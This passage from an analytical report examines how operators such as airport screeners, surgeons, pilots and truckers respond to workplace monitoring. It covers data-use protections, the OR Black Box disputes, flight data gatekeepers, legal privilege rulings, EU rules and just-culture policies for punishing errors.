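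The survey doesn't show how often people would act on their intentions. Crowdworkers can also leave a client they dislike and find another the same day, which few train drivers can do.

### How hiding from cameras leads to more cameras

In 2009, passengers at US airports made more than 7,000 complaints about belongings that vanished during security screening, according to Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye*. The Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, responded by installing cameras to watch them at checkpoints. Managers installed the cameras even though they thought airline staff were the more likely thieves, according to Boston College's *Curtis Chan*, a profile of one of the researchers who studied the results.

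*A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* (Anteby and Chan, 2018) draws on interviews with 89 employees and managers at one large urban airport. The screeners believed that managers had begun to search the footage for any misbehavior, such as reading a newspaper or checking a phone. This is function creep, the use of data for something other than its original purpose. The screeners felt that they were always on camera but never noticed as individuals. A manager might see a screener check her phone but miss her helping a frightened passenger.

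Some screeners responded by staying out of view. They took longer breaks, made extra trips to the bathroom and avoided talking to supervisors. Managers took this as evidence that they needed more surveillance, which gave the screeners more reason to hide. This cycle didn't require malice on either side. A manager who sees staff disappearing from a checkpoint has a real problem, because fewer screeners at their posts may mean less attention to passengers' bags.

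Whether such a cycle dies down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that every 10 extra hours of camera review lead screeners to spend 5 more hours out of sight, and that managers add one hour of review for each hour out of sight. The first 10 hours of review lead to another 5, then 2.5, and the total extra review levels off at 20 hours. If managers instead add two hours for each hour out of sight, every round brings another 10 hours of review and the total keeps growing. Anteby and Chan didn't measure these rates, but the arithmetic shows why managers can end the escalation by reacting less strongly, even if some screeners still dislike the cameras.

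The cameras didn't use AI, and interviews at one airport can't show how many long breaks were a response to the cameras rather than to a tedious job. AI review of all the footage could speed up the cycle, but it could also identify good work that the screeners thought nobody saw. In the factory Bernstein studied, crews produced more once curtains hid them from managers, and some of the methods workers had been hiding were better than the official one.

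### From students to surgeons

Operators differ from most of the people in these studies in ways that could make their resistance weaker or stronger. A student who thinks of too few fairground rides in an experiment loses nothing, whereas a train driver who silences an alarm can lose a job or kill somebody, which should deter most drivers. Operators may also find the reasons for monitoring more convincing. Siegel, König and Lazar suggest that monitoring may affect people differently in health care, where others depend on them, than on an assembly line. But an unfair score can end a surgeon's career, and fear of that could produce more resistance than laboratory tasks do. The difference between laboratory and workplace stress suggests that experiments with nothing at stake miss some of the harm.

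Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour, since participants can say they would quit an imaginary call centre without giving up a real job. Researchers can observe behaviour instead, even online. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, gave gig workers a real task, observed misconduct directly, and found that telling workers about the employer's values reduced it. But cheating on a short task is very different from unplugging a camera in an operating room, where colleagues may notice and a patient is in surgery.

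Small effects could still matter a great deal when one person can stop the monitoring. Suppose 60 people work in rooms with a recorder, and each independently has a 1% chance of unplugging it during a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 45%. If resentment raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 70%. The same change would hardly affect a hospital's response to sepsis alerts, because when one nurse in 60 stops answering them, the other 59 still do.

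## Data use rules: who may see the record and what it may be used for

Many people who are recorded at work seem to worry less about the camera than about who will watch the video. Most of the French operating-room staff, for example, expected surveillance by their superiors and feared that the recordings would be used in a legal dispute. Nurses increasingly have reason to ask where such data go. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) describes a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. Employers try to address these worries with data use rules, which set out who may see monitoring data, for what purpose and for how long, and whether anyone may use them in discipline or in court.

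### Seven kinds of protection

An employer who tells staff that their data are "protected" could mean at least seven things. A purpose limit restricts what the data may be used for, an access limit restricts who can open them, and a retention limit sets a deadline for deleting them. De-identification removes names, faces or voices. Confidentiality is a duty not to pass the data on. Legal privilege is a right to withhold the data from a court, and immunity from discipline is a promise not to punish people for what the data show.

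A recorder in an operating room might film a team closing a wound without counting the sponges and leaving one inside the patient. The same recording might capture a nurse complaining loudly about her manager. The manager would like to hear the complaint, and the patient may sue over the sponge.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit: training only | The manager may not use the remark in the nurse's appraisal. | A reviewer can still hear the remark and remember it. |
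| Access limit: safety committee only | The manager can't open the file. | A committee member can tell her what is in it. |
| Retention limit: deletion after 30 days | Nobody can watch the video in the sixth week. | Anyone with access can use or copy it before then. |
| De-identification: blurred faces, altered voices | A stranger can't recognise the team. | The manager can look up who was on duty. |
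| Confidentiality | The committee may not give the video to a journalist. | A court can order the hospital to hand it over. |
| Legal privilege | The patient's lawyer can't obtain the video. | The lawyer can question the nurse under oath and read the medical record. |
| Immunity from discipline | The hospital may not punish the surgeon for what the video shows. | The patient can sue, and the hospital can act on evidence from another source. |

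People easily confuse legal privilege with immunity from discipline. A hospital could keep a promise never to punish a surgeon over a recording and still have to give the recording to the patient's lawyer.

Deletion can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. The patient may not learn about the sponge for months, and by then the video is gone. If the surgeon asked for a count and someone gave her a wrong answer, she has lost her proof too. A US hospital also cannot rely on a 30-day rule to delete a recording it already knows is damaging, because it generally has to preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

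In *Surgical Black Box*, written for the malpractice insurer MedPro, Cascella advises hospitals to put in writing how long they will keep data, who is responsible for it and when they will delete recordings. She also suggests assuring teams that the recorder is not there to assign blame. This may calm people, but it gives them no immunity unless the assurance binds the hospital.

### What blurring leaves behind

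De-identification hides people's identities from strangers much better than from colleagues. With the OR Black Box, administrators could still see the room, time and patient number for each blurred recording.

Such details can identify staff even in a blurred clip. In a hypothetical hospital, 12 surgeons share two recorded operating rooms. A clip with no date or room could show any of them. If it shows a procedure that only two of them perform, a colleague has a one-in-two chance of guessing the surgeon. If the clip also comes with the room and starting time, the colleague can look up the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses in the rota.

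The hospital could remove the room and time from the record, or publish only monthly totals and leave out any procedure that fewer than five surgeons perform. But then nobody can ask the team why it skipped the count, and the surgeon who most needs advice won't get it.

Some hospital leaders want to know who is on the video. One at Duke University Hospital told MIT Technology Review that he would go to surgeons directly. That can be good management. If a surgeon's patients keep getting their antibiotics late, a quiet conversation may protect the next patient better than a chart of averages, and it isn't a punishment. But a surgeon at such a hospital can't count on blurring to keep him anonymous. His protection depends on what the hospital has promised about discipline and how the video may be used, and on whether he believes it.

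### How function creep happens

Function creep usually happens without bad faith. For example, a hospital installs cameras to study the timing of antibiotics. The same video shows who arrived late, and a manager investigating a complaint about lateness asks to see it. The hospital has already paid for the cameras, so this second use costs almost nothing. The pressure to use the video is greater after a serious injury, because a hospital that declines to look at its own video will seem to be hiding something.

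Some truckers told the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation, that safety managers had discussed footage recorded while the drivers were off duty. According to Wendt (2023), in *Research*, some women also complained of voyeurism, comments on their appearance and sexual harassment by the employees who reviewed the video. An access limit would not have helped these women, because the employees they complained about were the ones with access.

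Banning every new use would be too strict. Video collected for coaching can clear a driver after a crash, and few drivers would want their employer to withhold it then. A more workable rule would require a fresh decision for each new purpose, give the recorded staff a say in it, and allow the new use only for recordings made after that decision. A nurse who agreed to be recorded for a study of antibiotics would then know that the hospital can't use last month's video in a hearing about lateness.

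### The dispute at Faulkner Hospital

In November 2023 Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital in Boston announced that it was piloting the OR Black Box in two operating rooms. *BWFH is first in Massachusetts to pilot black box technology* explains that the recorder sends its data to Surgical Safety Technologies, which analyses them and returns a report on risks, efficiency and team performance. Douglas Smink, the chief of surgery, said the aim was to learn how to make the operating rooms safer.

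Brigham and Women's Faulkner Hospital promised patients, in its *Frequently Asked Questions About OR Black Box Technology for BWFH Patients*, that only a special committee would see the reports and recordings, and only for quality improvement and patient safety. Neither the committee nor the hospital would ever have the raw video. The software would blur bodies, faces and tattoos, neutralise skin and clothing, alter voices and remove any spoken names, and nobody could reverse the process.

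MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that about 60 staff nevertheless wrote a letter about the recorders, and that a grievance followed. Public accounts of the dispute don't include its outcome, so we can't tell from this case whether a grievance wins staff better rules.

The hospital promised to limit what the recordings could be used for and who could see them, and to de-identify them. It didn't say how long it would keep them or mention discipline or lawsuits, and a wary nurse might notice those gaps. The hospital may have told its staff more than it told patients. But even perfect blurring does little to hide a team's identity when only two rooms have recorders, and a hospital that sets up a committee can usually change its members or remit.

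A separate dispute began in 2024 at Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston. Its nurses told CBS News, in *Nurses at Boston hospital say operating room cameras violate staff and patient*, that they learned about cameras on the operating-room walls only after they had been installed. The hospital replied that the cameras belonged to a system in use since 2008, showed only the surgical field and recorded nothing. It also said that nursing staff had to switch the cameras on, but the nurses said they did not do so.

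Although these weren't OR Black Box recorders, rules about who may watch a recording can't reassure people who don't know whether one exists. The hospital said patients gave written consent, but George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, thought the form mattered less than whether someone had talked to the patient and made sure they understood. Staff could reasonably expect someone to do the same for them.

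### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Pilots have worked under near-total recording for decades, with rules their unions helped write. In flight data monitoring, an airline collects the digital record of every routine flight, and software flags departures from preset limits, such as a descent of more than 1,000 feet a minute on the approach to landing. The airline then looks for patterns across flights. If many crews come in too fast at one airport, the cause may be the approach procedure rather than the pilots. The software described in the US guidance compares readings with fixed thresholds and needs no trained model, but a model could score the same flights, and the same questions would arise about who sees the scores.

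The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a voluntary trial in 1995. Airlines and pilot associations liked the programme but said they would not continue unless the FAA wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations. The FAA did so in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which created 14 CFR 13.401. An earlier draft would have barred the FAA from using flight data to punish but allowed their use in "remedial" enforcement. The FAA removed the remedial clause after most commenters objected strongly, some writing that it "utterly destroys the spirit" of such programmes.

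Under the final rule, the FAA will not use flight data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan, send the FAA aggregate data and report what it does to correct problems. The FAA can withdraw its approval, for example if the airline fails to fix a hazard that the data reveal. Withdrawal ends the protection only for data collected afterwards, so pilots keep the protection they had on earlier flights.

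The rule binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots. The FAA can still act on evidence from other sources, and it said it would use the aggregate trends to decide where to send inspectors.

The gatekeeper provides most of the pilots' protection from their employer. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance that the agency still lists as active, the software hides identifying details early in the processing. The gatekeeper, typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, keeps a secure means of linking a flight to its crew for a limited time. If the monitoring team wants to ask a pilot why an aircraft descended so fast, the gatekeeper must agree, and normally calls the pilot. The pilot may explain that air traffic control kept the aircraft high until late in the approach, and the team receives that explanation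 without learning who gave it.

Operating-room recorders lack this middle position. Staff don't feel safe when administrators can identify them by matching a recording's time to the rota, but if the recordings were anonymized more strictly, nobody would know which team to ask about what happened.

Pilots' unions want more protection than the FAA requires. IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), a model contract from the international federation of pilots' associations, makes the union representative the only person who can link data to a crew. Managers who oversee pilots may never hold that job. The monitoring group can ask for a crew's identity only if all its members agree. Pilots may decline an interview without punishment, and nothing goes in their personal files. The group may ask a pilot to take extra training, as long as the training is confidential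 and isn't a test.

The template also notes that a combination of harmless details might identify someone, and it leaves the airline and union to define "identifiable data" together. It warns that pilots might stop taking the gatekeeper's calls seriously if they get too many.

It lists what a union wants, so it doesn't establish what airlines sign. The best sign that pilots trust the arrangement is that they have stayed in it. Writing to the FAA for the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, Jangelis (2026) said approved plans help build pilot trust and asked the agency to keep reviewing them. That is a union's opinion and not a measure of behaviour, but pilots' groups had once threatened to leave.

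A gatekeeper would be harder to set up in a hospital than at an airline. The two pilots in a cockpit usually share an employer and a union. A surgical team may include a surgeon in private practice, an employed anaesthetist and unionised nurses, and the nurses may not want a surgeon to be the one who can identify them. A hospital could appoint one gatekeeper for each profession, but a single recording would often need all of them. A ceiling camera also records people's bodies and conversations, whereas a flight recorder measures the aircraft.

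### When a court wants the record

AVweb's *FOQA* lists three legal worries about flight data: enforcement by the FAA, release to the public and use in civil lawsuits. The 2001 rule deals with enforcement. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) covers public release of the data the agency receives. Lawsuits remain a problem, as airlines discovered when courts considered employees' voluntary safety reports.

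In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people, and lawyers for the plaintiffs asked for the airline's safety reports. Comair argued that the reports were privileged. The court disagreed, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). The regulations limited what the FAA could disclose but gave the airline no right to withhold reports in a lawsuit. The court also reasoned that the reports would not become public if the plaintiffs were required to keep them confidential.

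The pilots' union warned that the ruling could destroy the reporting programme nationwide, and Southwest Airlines, a competitor, took Comair's side. According to Claims Journal (2008), the judge rejected the airline's argument, comparing it to cymbals "banging together very loudly", and said that Congress or the FAA would have to change the rules if they wanted the reports kept out of court.

Five years later the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York reached the same result in *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al* (2013), in lawsuits over a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. The judge declined to follow another court's 1997 decision, which had created a limited privilege for such reports. The judge noted that Congress had specifically protected cockpit voice recordings and had considered the fear that employees would stop reporting, yet had created no privilege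 for the reports. If a court won't protect reports from a federal programme with its own statute and regulations, a hospital or trucking firm can hardly expect one to honour a confidentiality policy it wrote itself.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals claim a legal privilege for "patient safety work product", which mainly means information that a hospital assembles to report to a registered patient safety organisation, and the analysis that goes with it. A patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it, and a state licensing board can't use it to discipline a doctor. In a criminal case, a judge may allow its use after examining it in private, if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

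The Act doesn't cover the patient's medical record, or information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its patient safety system. Courts have ruled against hospitals based on these limits. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, that the Act didn't cover reports of harmful incidents that state law required the hospital to keep.

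A committee's analysis of the missing sponge would therefore have a good chance of protection if the hospital prepared it for a patient safety organisation. Protection for the video itself is less certain. If the hospital files the video in the patient's medical record, or also uses it to manage staff, a court may decide that it was never patient safety work product. The hospital can therefore lose its privilege, as well as the trust of its staff, through function creep.

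Privilege also has a drawback for patients. A privileged video may help a hospital prevent future injuries, but a patient who has already been injured may have to rely on written notes and other people's memories. Most of the French patients who had suffered a complication wanted to be able to use recordings as legal evidence.

### Why truckers rate one camera 2 and another 8

Truck cameras have no comparable privilege, and drivers judge them partly by who may end up watching. ATRI published a survey of 2,100 drivers in 2023. CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* (2026) reports that those who already worked with a driver-facing camera gave it an overall approval score of 2.24 out of 10, though Wendt's account gives 2.6. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* (2023) reports that drivers with road-facing cameras gave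 those 8.19. The hardware is much the same, so a dislike of video itself can't explain the difference.

One driver gave the example of someone running a red light and hitting a truck. The road-facing camera proves that the trucker had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows him taking a drink at that moment, and a lawyer or his own company uses that footage to blame him.

ATRI's *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras* reports that approval was 87% higher where carriers used the footage for specific proactive safety measures. Wendt lists these as coaching drivers, training them and improving the company's safety programme. This fits the experiment in which people minded monitoring less when it was meant to develop them. But even from the overall average of 2.24, an 87% increase would bring approval to only about 4.2, roughly half the score of a road-facing camera. Carriers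 that coach well may also pay better or have more considerate dispatchers, so the footage policy may not explain the whole difference.

But the drivers' most common suggestion, made by 18.8% of them, was to look at footage only after a crash and never use it for coaching. Another 11.6% wanted less nitpicking. Perhaps drivers who have had useful coaching value it, while those who expect a list of complaints would rather have none. A rule that footage may be used only for coaching could please the first group and alarm the second, depending on who does the coaching.

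Drivers were clearer about access. About 64% thought safety directors should be able to review the video, and 47% wanted full access for the driver. They least favoured access for executives and dispatchers. They preferred cameras that save video only when something happens, but even these scored only 1.86 for protecting privacy, against 1.58 for cameras that record continuously. Many asked for a shutter they could close by hand when off duty. Unlike a written policy, a shutter lets a driver see for himself that the camera can't film him in bed.

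Keeping video out of court can hurt drivers. Legal and insurance experts surveyed by ATRI said that driver-facing footage, when available, cleared the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of lawsuits. Drivers who had been through litigation with such footage viewed the cameras more favourably. But if a company repeatedly coaches a driver about a habit that later contributes to a crash, jurors may take the coaching records as proof of a negligent safety programme. Even if a rule limits footage to coaching, a lawyer can still ask for it.

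These scores measure attitudes, so they don't show whether drivers covered fewer lenses or had fewer crashes. In June 2026 ATRI asked carriers for safety figures from before and after they installed in-cab monitoring, with replies due by 24 July. It said it would look for data-handling practices associated with better results, but it does not appear to have published findings yet.

### European rules

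European law goes further for driver monitoring, leaving almost no data to hand over. Poultney (2026) reports in *Worried about Flock cameras?* that every new car in the European Union has had to include driver monitoring since July 2026. The requirement comes from the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which also covers new vans, trucks and buses and calls for a system that warns distracted drivers.

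The regulation requires these systems to work in a closed loop. A sensor, usually a camera, observes the driver, a processor in the vehicle judges whether he is looking at the road, and the vehicle warns him if he isn't. The system may not continuously record or keep data beyond what this task needs. It must delete the data immediately after processing, and nobody may give third parties access to it.

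A trucker with only this system gets live alerts, and no one reviews recordings of him afterward. He is more like the Subaru owners, few of whom gave privacy as a reason for turning their monitors off, than like a driver whose fleet keeps video. But managers cannot use the system to coach him, and it keeps no footage that could clear him after a crash. The closed-loop rule applies only to the legally required system. If his employer installs a second camera, general data protection and employment law governs that footage.

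Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned workplace AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion, and its preamble mentions systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore doesn't cover a drowsiness camera in a train cab. A hospital that used operating-room audio to score how angry its surgeons sounded would probably break the law unless it could show a real medical or safety purpose.

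The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Employers who use it will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for worker monitoring.

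The Act won't by itself let a nurse who has been told about the monitoring veto it, or stop her employer from using a lawful score in a disciplinary hearing. A log kept for six months may also outlast the video it describes, so a surgeon could face a bad score after the hospital has deleted the recording that would explain it.

### Whether a promise survives a new manager

Managers who wrote a policy by themselves can usually change it without asking anyone. Truckers in ATRI's survey asked for strict agreements to prevent sudden changes in which they had no say. Some proposed legally binding contracts or outside auditors.

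How long the hospital keeps recordings matters because managers may later drop the promise not to use them in discipline. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new manager, or an existing one under pressure, does so, a recording kept for five years has a 41% chance of still being there when that happens (1 − 0.9⁵). For a recording deleted after 30 days, the chance is under 1%. Quick deletion means staff don't have to trust future managers with old recordings, though they do have to trust that the hospital really deletes them, which an outside auditor can check.

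The pilots' template handles the same risk by dividing control between the airline and the union. Both must agree to any amendment, and each monitors the other's compliance. If someone misuses the data, either side can revoke the whole agreement, and the people responsible are held accountable. An airline that broke the agreement to punish one pilot could lose the cooperation of all the others. A manager who expects to leave next year may not care much about that, which is a reason to give the gatekeeper, rather than the manager, the means of identifying a crew.

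Dividing control can also be dangerous. If identifying a pilot requires a unanimous vote, one member can shield someone who keeps endangering passengers. The US rule does not protect criminal or deliberate acts, and the template allows confidential training without naming anyone, but a hospital that copied these arrangements would still need a way to stop a dangerous surgeon before the next operation.

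A contract between an employer and a union does not bind an injured patient or a judge. Only a statute can create a dependable privilege, and US courts have been reluctant to create one where no statute does. Without that privilege, an employer can promise to oppose a demand for footage but cannot promise that it will succeed. It can also keep less video, delete it sooner where the law allows, and tell staff before they agree to the camera that a court may later ask to see the footage.

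## Just culture: when an error may be punished

Even when data use rules settle who may watch a recording, an organization still has to decide what happens when that person sees a nurse skip a safety check. Many hospitals and airlines have a just-culture policy, which allows punishment for reckless or deliberate violations but not for honest errors. Operators who could rely on such a policy would have less to fear from monitoring. But nearly all the evidence comes from schemes in which workers report their own mistakes, without cameras or AI.

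### What the term means

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, described a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which people willingly supply safety information and also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from GAIN, an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, starts from his definition. In its foreword, Reason contrasts just culture with the "no-blame" policies of the 1990s, which he thought improved on routine punishment but gave managers no way to deal with people who wilfully and repeatedly did dangerous things. Aviation organisations that had tried to draw this line judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events culpable, so most people could report theirs safely.

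David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, helped bring the idea into health care. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) cites testimony to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2% to 3% of major errors, because staff often reported only what they couldn't conceal. Marx wanted hospitals to stop punishing honest mistakes so that staff would report more of them. But he also thought hospitals could not excuse every kind of conduct just because someone reported it.

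Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects that guidance of this kind concentrates on where to draw the line between acceptable and culpable acts and neglects who draws it. He thinks an act becomes culpable only when somebody judges it so, and different people may judge the same act differently. His example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where prosecutors charged him with manslaughter after three of his patients died during or soon after surgery. The deaths could instead have led to questions about how the country admits foreign surgeons, or why a hospital gave him medical students as assistants rather than regular junior staff. Dekker doesn't want to excuse everyone, but he thinks people who help decide what to fix are more accountable than people who have merely taken the blame.

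A just-culture policy binds the employer that adopts it, but not a prosecutor, a licensing board or a patient's lawyer, so it doesn't give workers legal immunity. And immunity from prosecution doesn't by itself stop an employer from firing someone.

### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government patient safety site, Marx sorts unsafe acts into three classes. A human error is inadvertent, like picking up the wrong vial. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person has come to think is safe or justified, like a nurse skipping the second identity check because she knows her patient. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, like driving drunk. Marx would respond to errors by improving the system, to at-risk behaviour mainly by coaching, and to recklessness with punishment.

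In practice, one incident can fall into several of these classes. Marx's 2001 primer describes a phlebotomist, a worker who draws blood, whose patient was annoyed by the bright lights. To let the patient rest, she knowingly broke a rule by taking the tubes to the nurses' station to label them. There she mistakenly labelled someone else's tube as well, and the patient later had a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Mislabelling the tube was an error, and Marx also counts it as negligent. Leaving the bedside was a deliberate violation, but he doesn't call it reckless, because she saw no significant risk in it.

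Marx would judge these choices the same way if the patient had come to no harm. Many workplaces judge by the outcome instead. GAIN describes "yellow light" rules, which managers expect workers to break. If there is an accident, managers punish workers for breaking them, so a worker can't tell in advance whether an ordinary shift will lead to a disciplinary hearing.

Reviewers often use Reason's substitution test to decide whether blame is fair. They imagine replacing the person with an equally motivated, competent and qualified colleague, and ask people in the same job whether that colleague might have done the same in those circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. Reason's foresight test comes first, and the question there is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a dangerous mistake more likely, such as clowning around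 on the job or working while drunk.

### A check that everyone skips

Suppose an operating-room recorder shows a surgeon closing a wound without the final checklist pause. Nobody in the room objects, and the circulating nurse ticks the box for the pause anyway. The patient recovers well. Reviewers then watch 40 other operations from the same unit and find that teams skipped the pause in 34 of them. This example is invented, but nurses in Copenhagen did tick the box for introductions that their teams hadn't made.

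The reviewers should first confirm that the team skipped the check, rather than doing it silently or too early to get credit for it. If the team did skip it and everyone knew the rule, the omission was a knowing violation, not a slip.

Skipping the pause passes the substitution test easily, since 85% of the comparison teams also skipped it. The recorder has improved the test because reviewers can count what colleagues did, whereas colleagues who have to imagine what they would have done may judge themselves too kindly. However, the count shows only that skipping the pause is normal, and a normal practice could still leave a sponge in a patient.

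The experts would classify the case in different ways. In Reason's decision tree, knowingly breaking a workable procedure is a "possible reckless violation", though he also wants reviewers to consider whether the habit has become local practice. If the procedure was unworkable, perhaps because the schedule required the surgeon to be in another room, it counts as a system-induced violation. Marx told PSNet that hospitals had first treated skipped pauses as reckless and then begun to tolerate them, which turned them into at-risk behaviour. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden whose scheme GAIN reprints, would call this a routine violation. He would coach everybody, including the managers who condoned it, and have them either show that the rule is unnecessary or make sure people follow it.

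Punishing the one team whose video came up first would be hard to defend on any of these views. The hospital could instead find out why teams skip the pause, fix the schedule if that is the cause, and announce a date after which it will treat skipping as reckless. Marx thinks a hospital may do this, but only if it then enforces the rule, because staff will test whether it means to. It would also have to treat surgeons and nurses alike. When his firm asked hospital staff about a doctor and a nurse who had both neglected hand hygiene, staff had radically different views of what accountability should mean for each.

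The nurse's tick needs a separate judgement, because Reason applies his tests to each unsafe act. A false entry is arguably worse than the omission, since it hides the omission from anyone who relies on the record. In another of Marx's cases, a laboratory technologist forged a colleague's initials to make it look as if a second person had checked a unit of blood. Marx calls that reckless, even though the blood was right. But if every nurse in the unit ticks the box, each passes the substitution test. A unit could use the test to excuse almost anything that enough people did, so the test shouldn't decide a case alone.

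### How much resistance comes from fear of blame

The argument for just culture as a remedy for resistance has four steps. Operators resist monitoring because they fear blame. A just-culture policy sets a limit on blame that they find credible. That limit covers what the monitor records. Operators therefore stop resisting and use the tools.

An episode in New Zealand supports the first step unusually well. In June 1995 an Ansett airliner crashed near Palmerston North, killing four people on board. According to Dekker, investigators gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, and the pilots, who had survived, faced manslaughter charges. Other pilots sued to keep the police from using such recordings, arguing that the recordings were only for safety and education, but the prosecutors won. Pilots soon began disabling the voice recorders on their own flights, and New Zealand changed the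 law to restrict use of the recordings. Dekker doesn't say how many pilots did this, or whether they stopped once the law had changed. The recorders had no AI, but pilots had flown with them before the court case, so a general dislike of being recorded can't easily explain why they began disabling the recorders after it.

Fear explains much less about other kinds of resistance. A driver who turns off a beeping camera in his own car isn't worried about discipline, and a nurse with a broken scanner needs a working one. Even the reluctance to report mistakes has several causes. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review of research on incident reporting, includes interviews with operating-theatre and intensive-care staff in Iran. Nurses feared for their jobs, but reporting also took time on understaffed wards, and nobody had defined what counted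 as an error. A promise not to punish honest mistakes addresses only the fear.

### Denmark's law on safety reports

Several countries and companies have introduced or lost limits on blame, which makes it easier to test whether such a limit can be credible enough to change behaviour. In 1997 freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation authority to disclose the contents of safety reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to a presentation by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

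In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept his members from reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to make its case. The resulting law took effect in August 2001. It required staff to report, barred the authorities from disclosing the reports, and protected people from prosecution based on what they had reported, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). GAIN adds that the law also protected them from discipline. To qualify for protection, a controller had to report within 72 hours, and the event could not involve an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

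Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the new reports were about kinds of event that controllers had hardly reported before, so a fairer comparison is the number of reported losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Those reports rose roughly threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%. If they had still been at half their 1996 level when the law came in, a 75% rise would not quite have restored them to that level.

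It isn't clear how much of this was due to the protection from punishment, because reporting became compulsory and confidential at the same time. Naviair also briefed every controller, let them report from any computer and set up a department of six investigators who told people what had come of their reports. The reports led to action, for instance on many cases in which aircraft or vehicles might have strayed onto a runway. But neither the Danish paper nor GAIN gives figures showing that flying became safer.

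The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abort its takeoff from Schiphol in poor visibility because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon, writing for an aviation news site, says incident reports fell by 50% afterwards, so the prosecution apparently deterred reporting even without a punishment.

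These cases are good evidence that people who hold safety information respond to the risk of exposure and punishment. They are weaker evidence for just-culture policies, because Denmark wrote its controllers' immunity into law and made it an offence for officials to leak a report. A hospital cannot do either through its own policy.

### Four airlines without a reporting programme

US airlines tried to protect reports by agreement. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots or other staff report their own mistakes to a committee, typically with members from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee can require training or other corrections, but the airline may not use the report for discipline outside the programme. The protection does not cover apparent crimes, substance abuse or intentional falsification. American Airlines started the first programme in 1994, and by the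 end of 2008 more than 70 operators had nearly 170 programmes.

Each programme expired after two years unless all three parties agreed to renew it. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) describes how the pilots' programmes lapsed at Delta in 2006 and at American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. Everyone involved said they supported the idea, but they disagreed over whether, and when, an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report. The union at American accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses and, according to NBC DFW, would not accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless".

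The airlines and unions shared a vocabulary but still couldn't agree on who should apply it, which is Dekker's point. In January 2009, Delta reached a deal on a revised programme modelled on one at Northwest, with which it had merged. American's programme resumed on 27 March. In Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009), the foundation's president called it the last big programme to return.

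The lapses are weak evidence about safety because AeroSafety World gives no counts of the reports lost or of the incidents that followed. The Flight Safety Foundation and others campaigning for legal protection estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties, but nobody measured the loss at the four airlines. The lapses do show that pilots who had reported for years would give up the whole arrangement when they thought the airline had changed which errors could be punished.

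They could do so because they had something to withhold. An American Airlines manager thought the trouble would probably not have arisen without the renewal rule, and wanted to make the programmes permanent. The safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association disagreed, saying that the programmes depended on trust, which new people had to build again. An expiry date also gives a union an opportunity to object.

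### Just culture in hospitals

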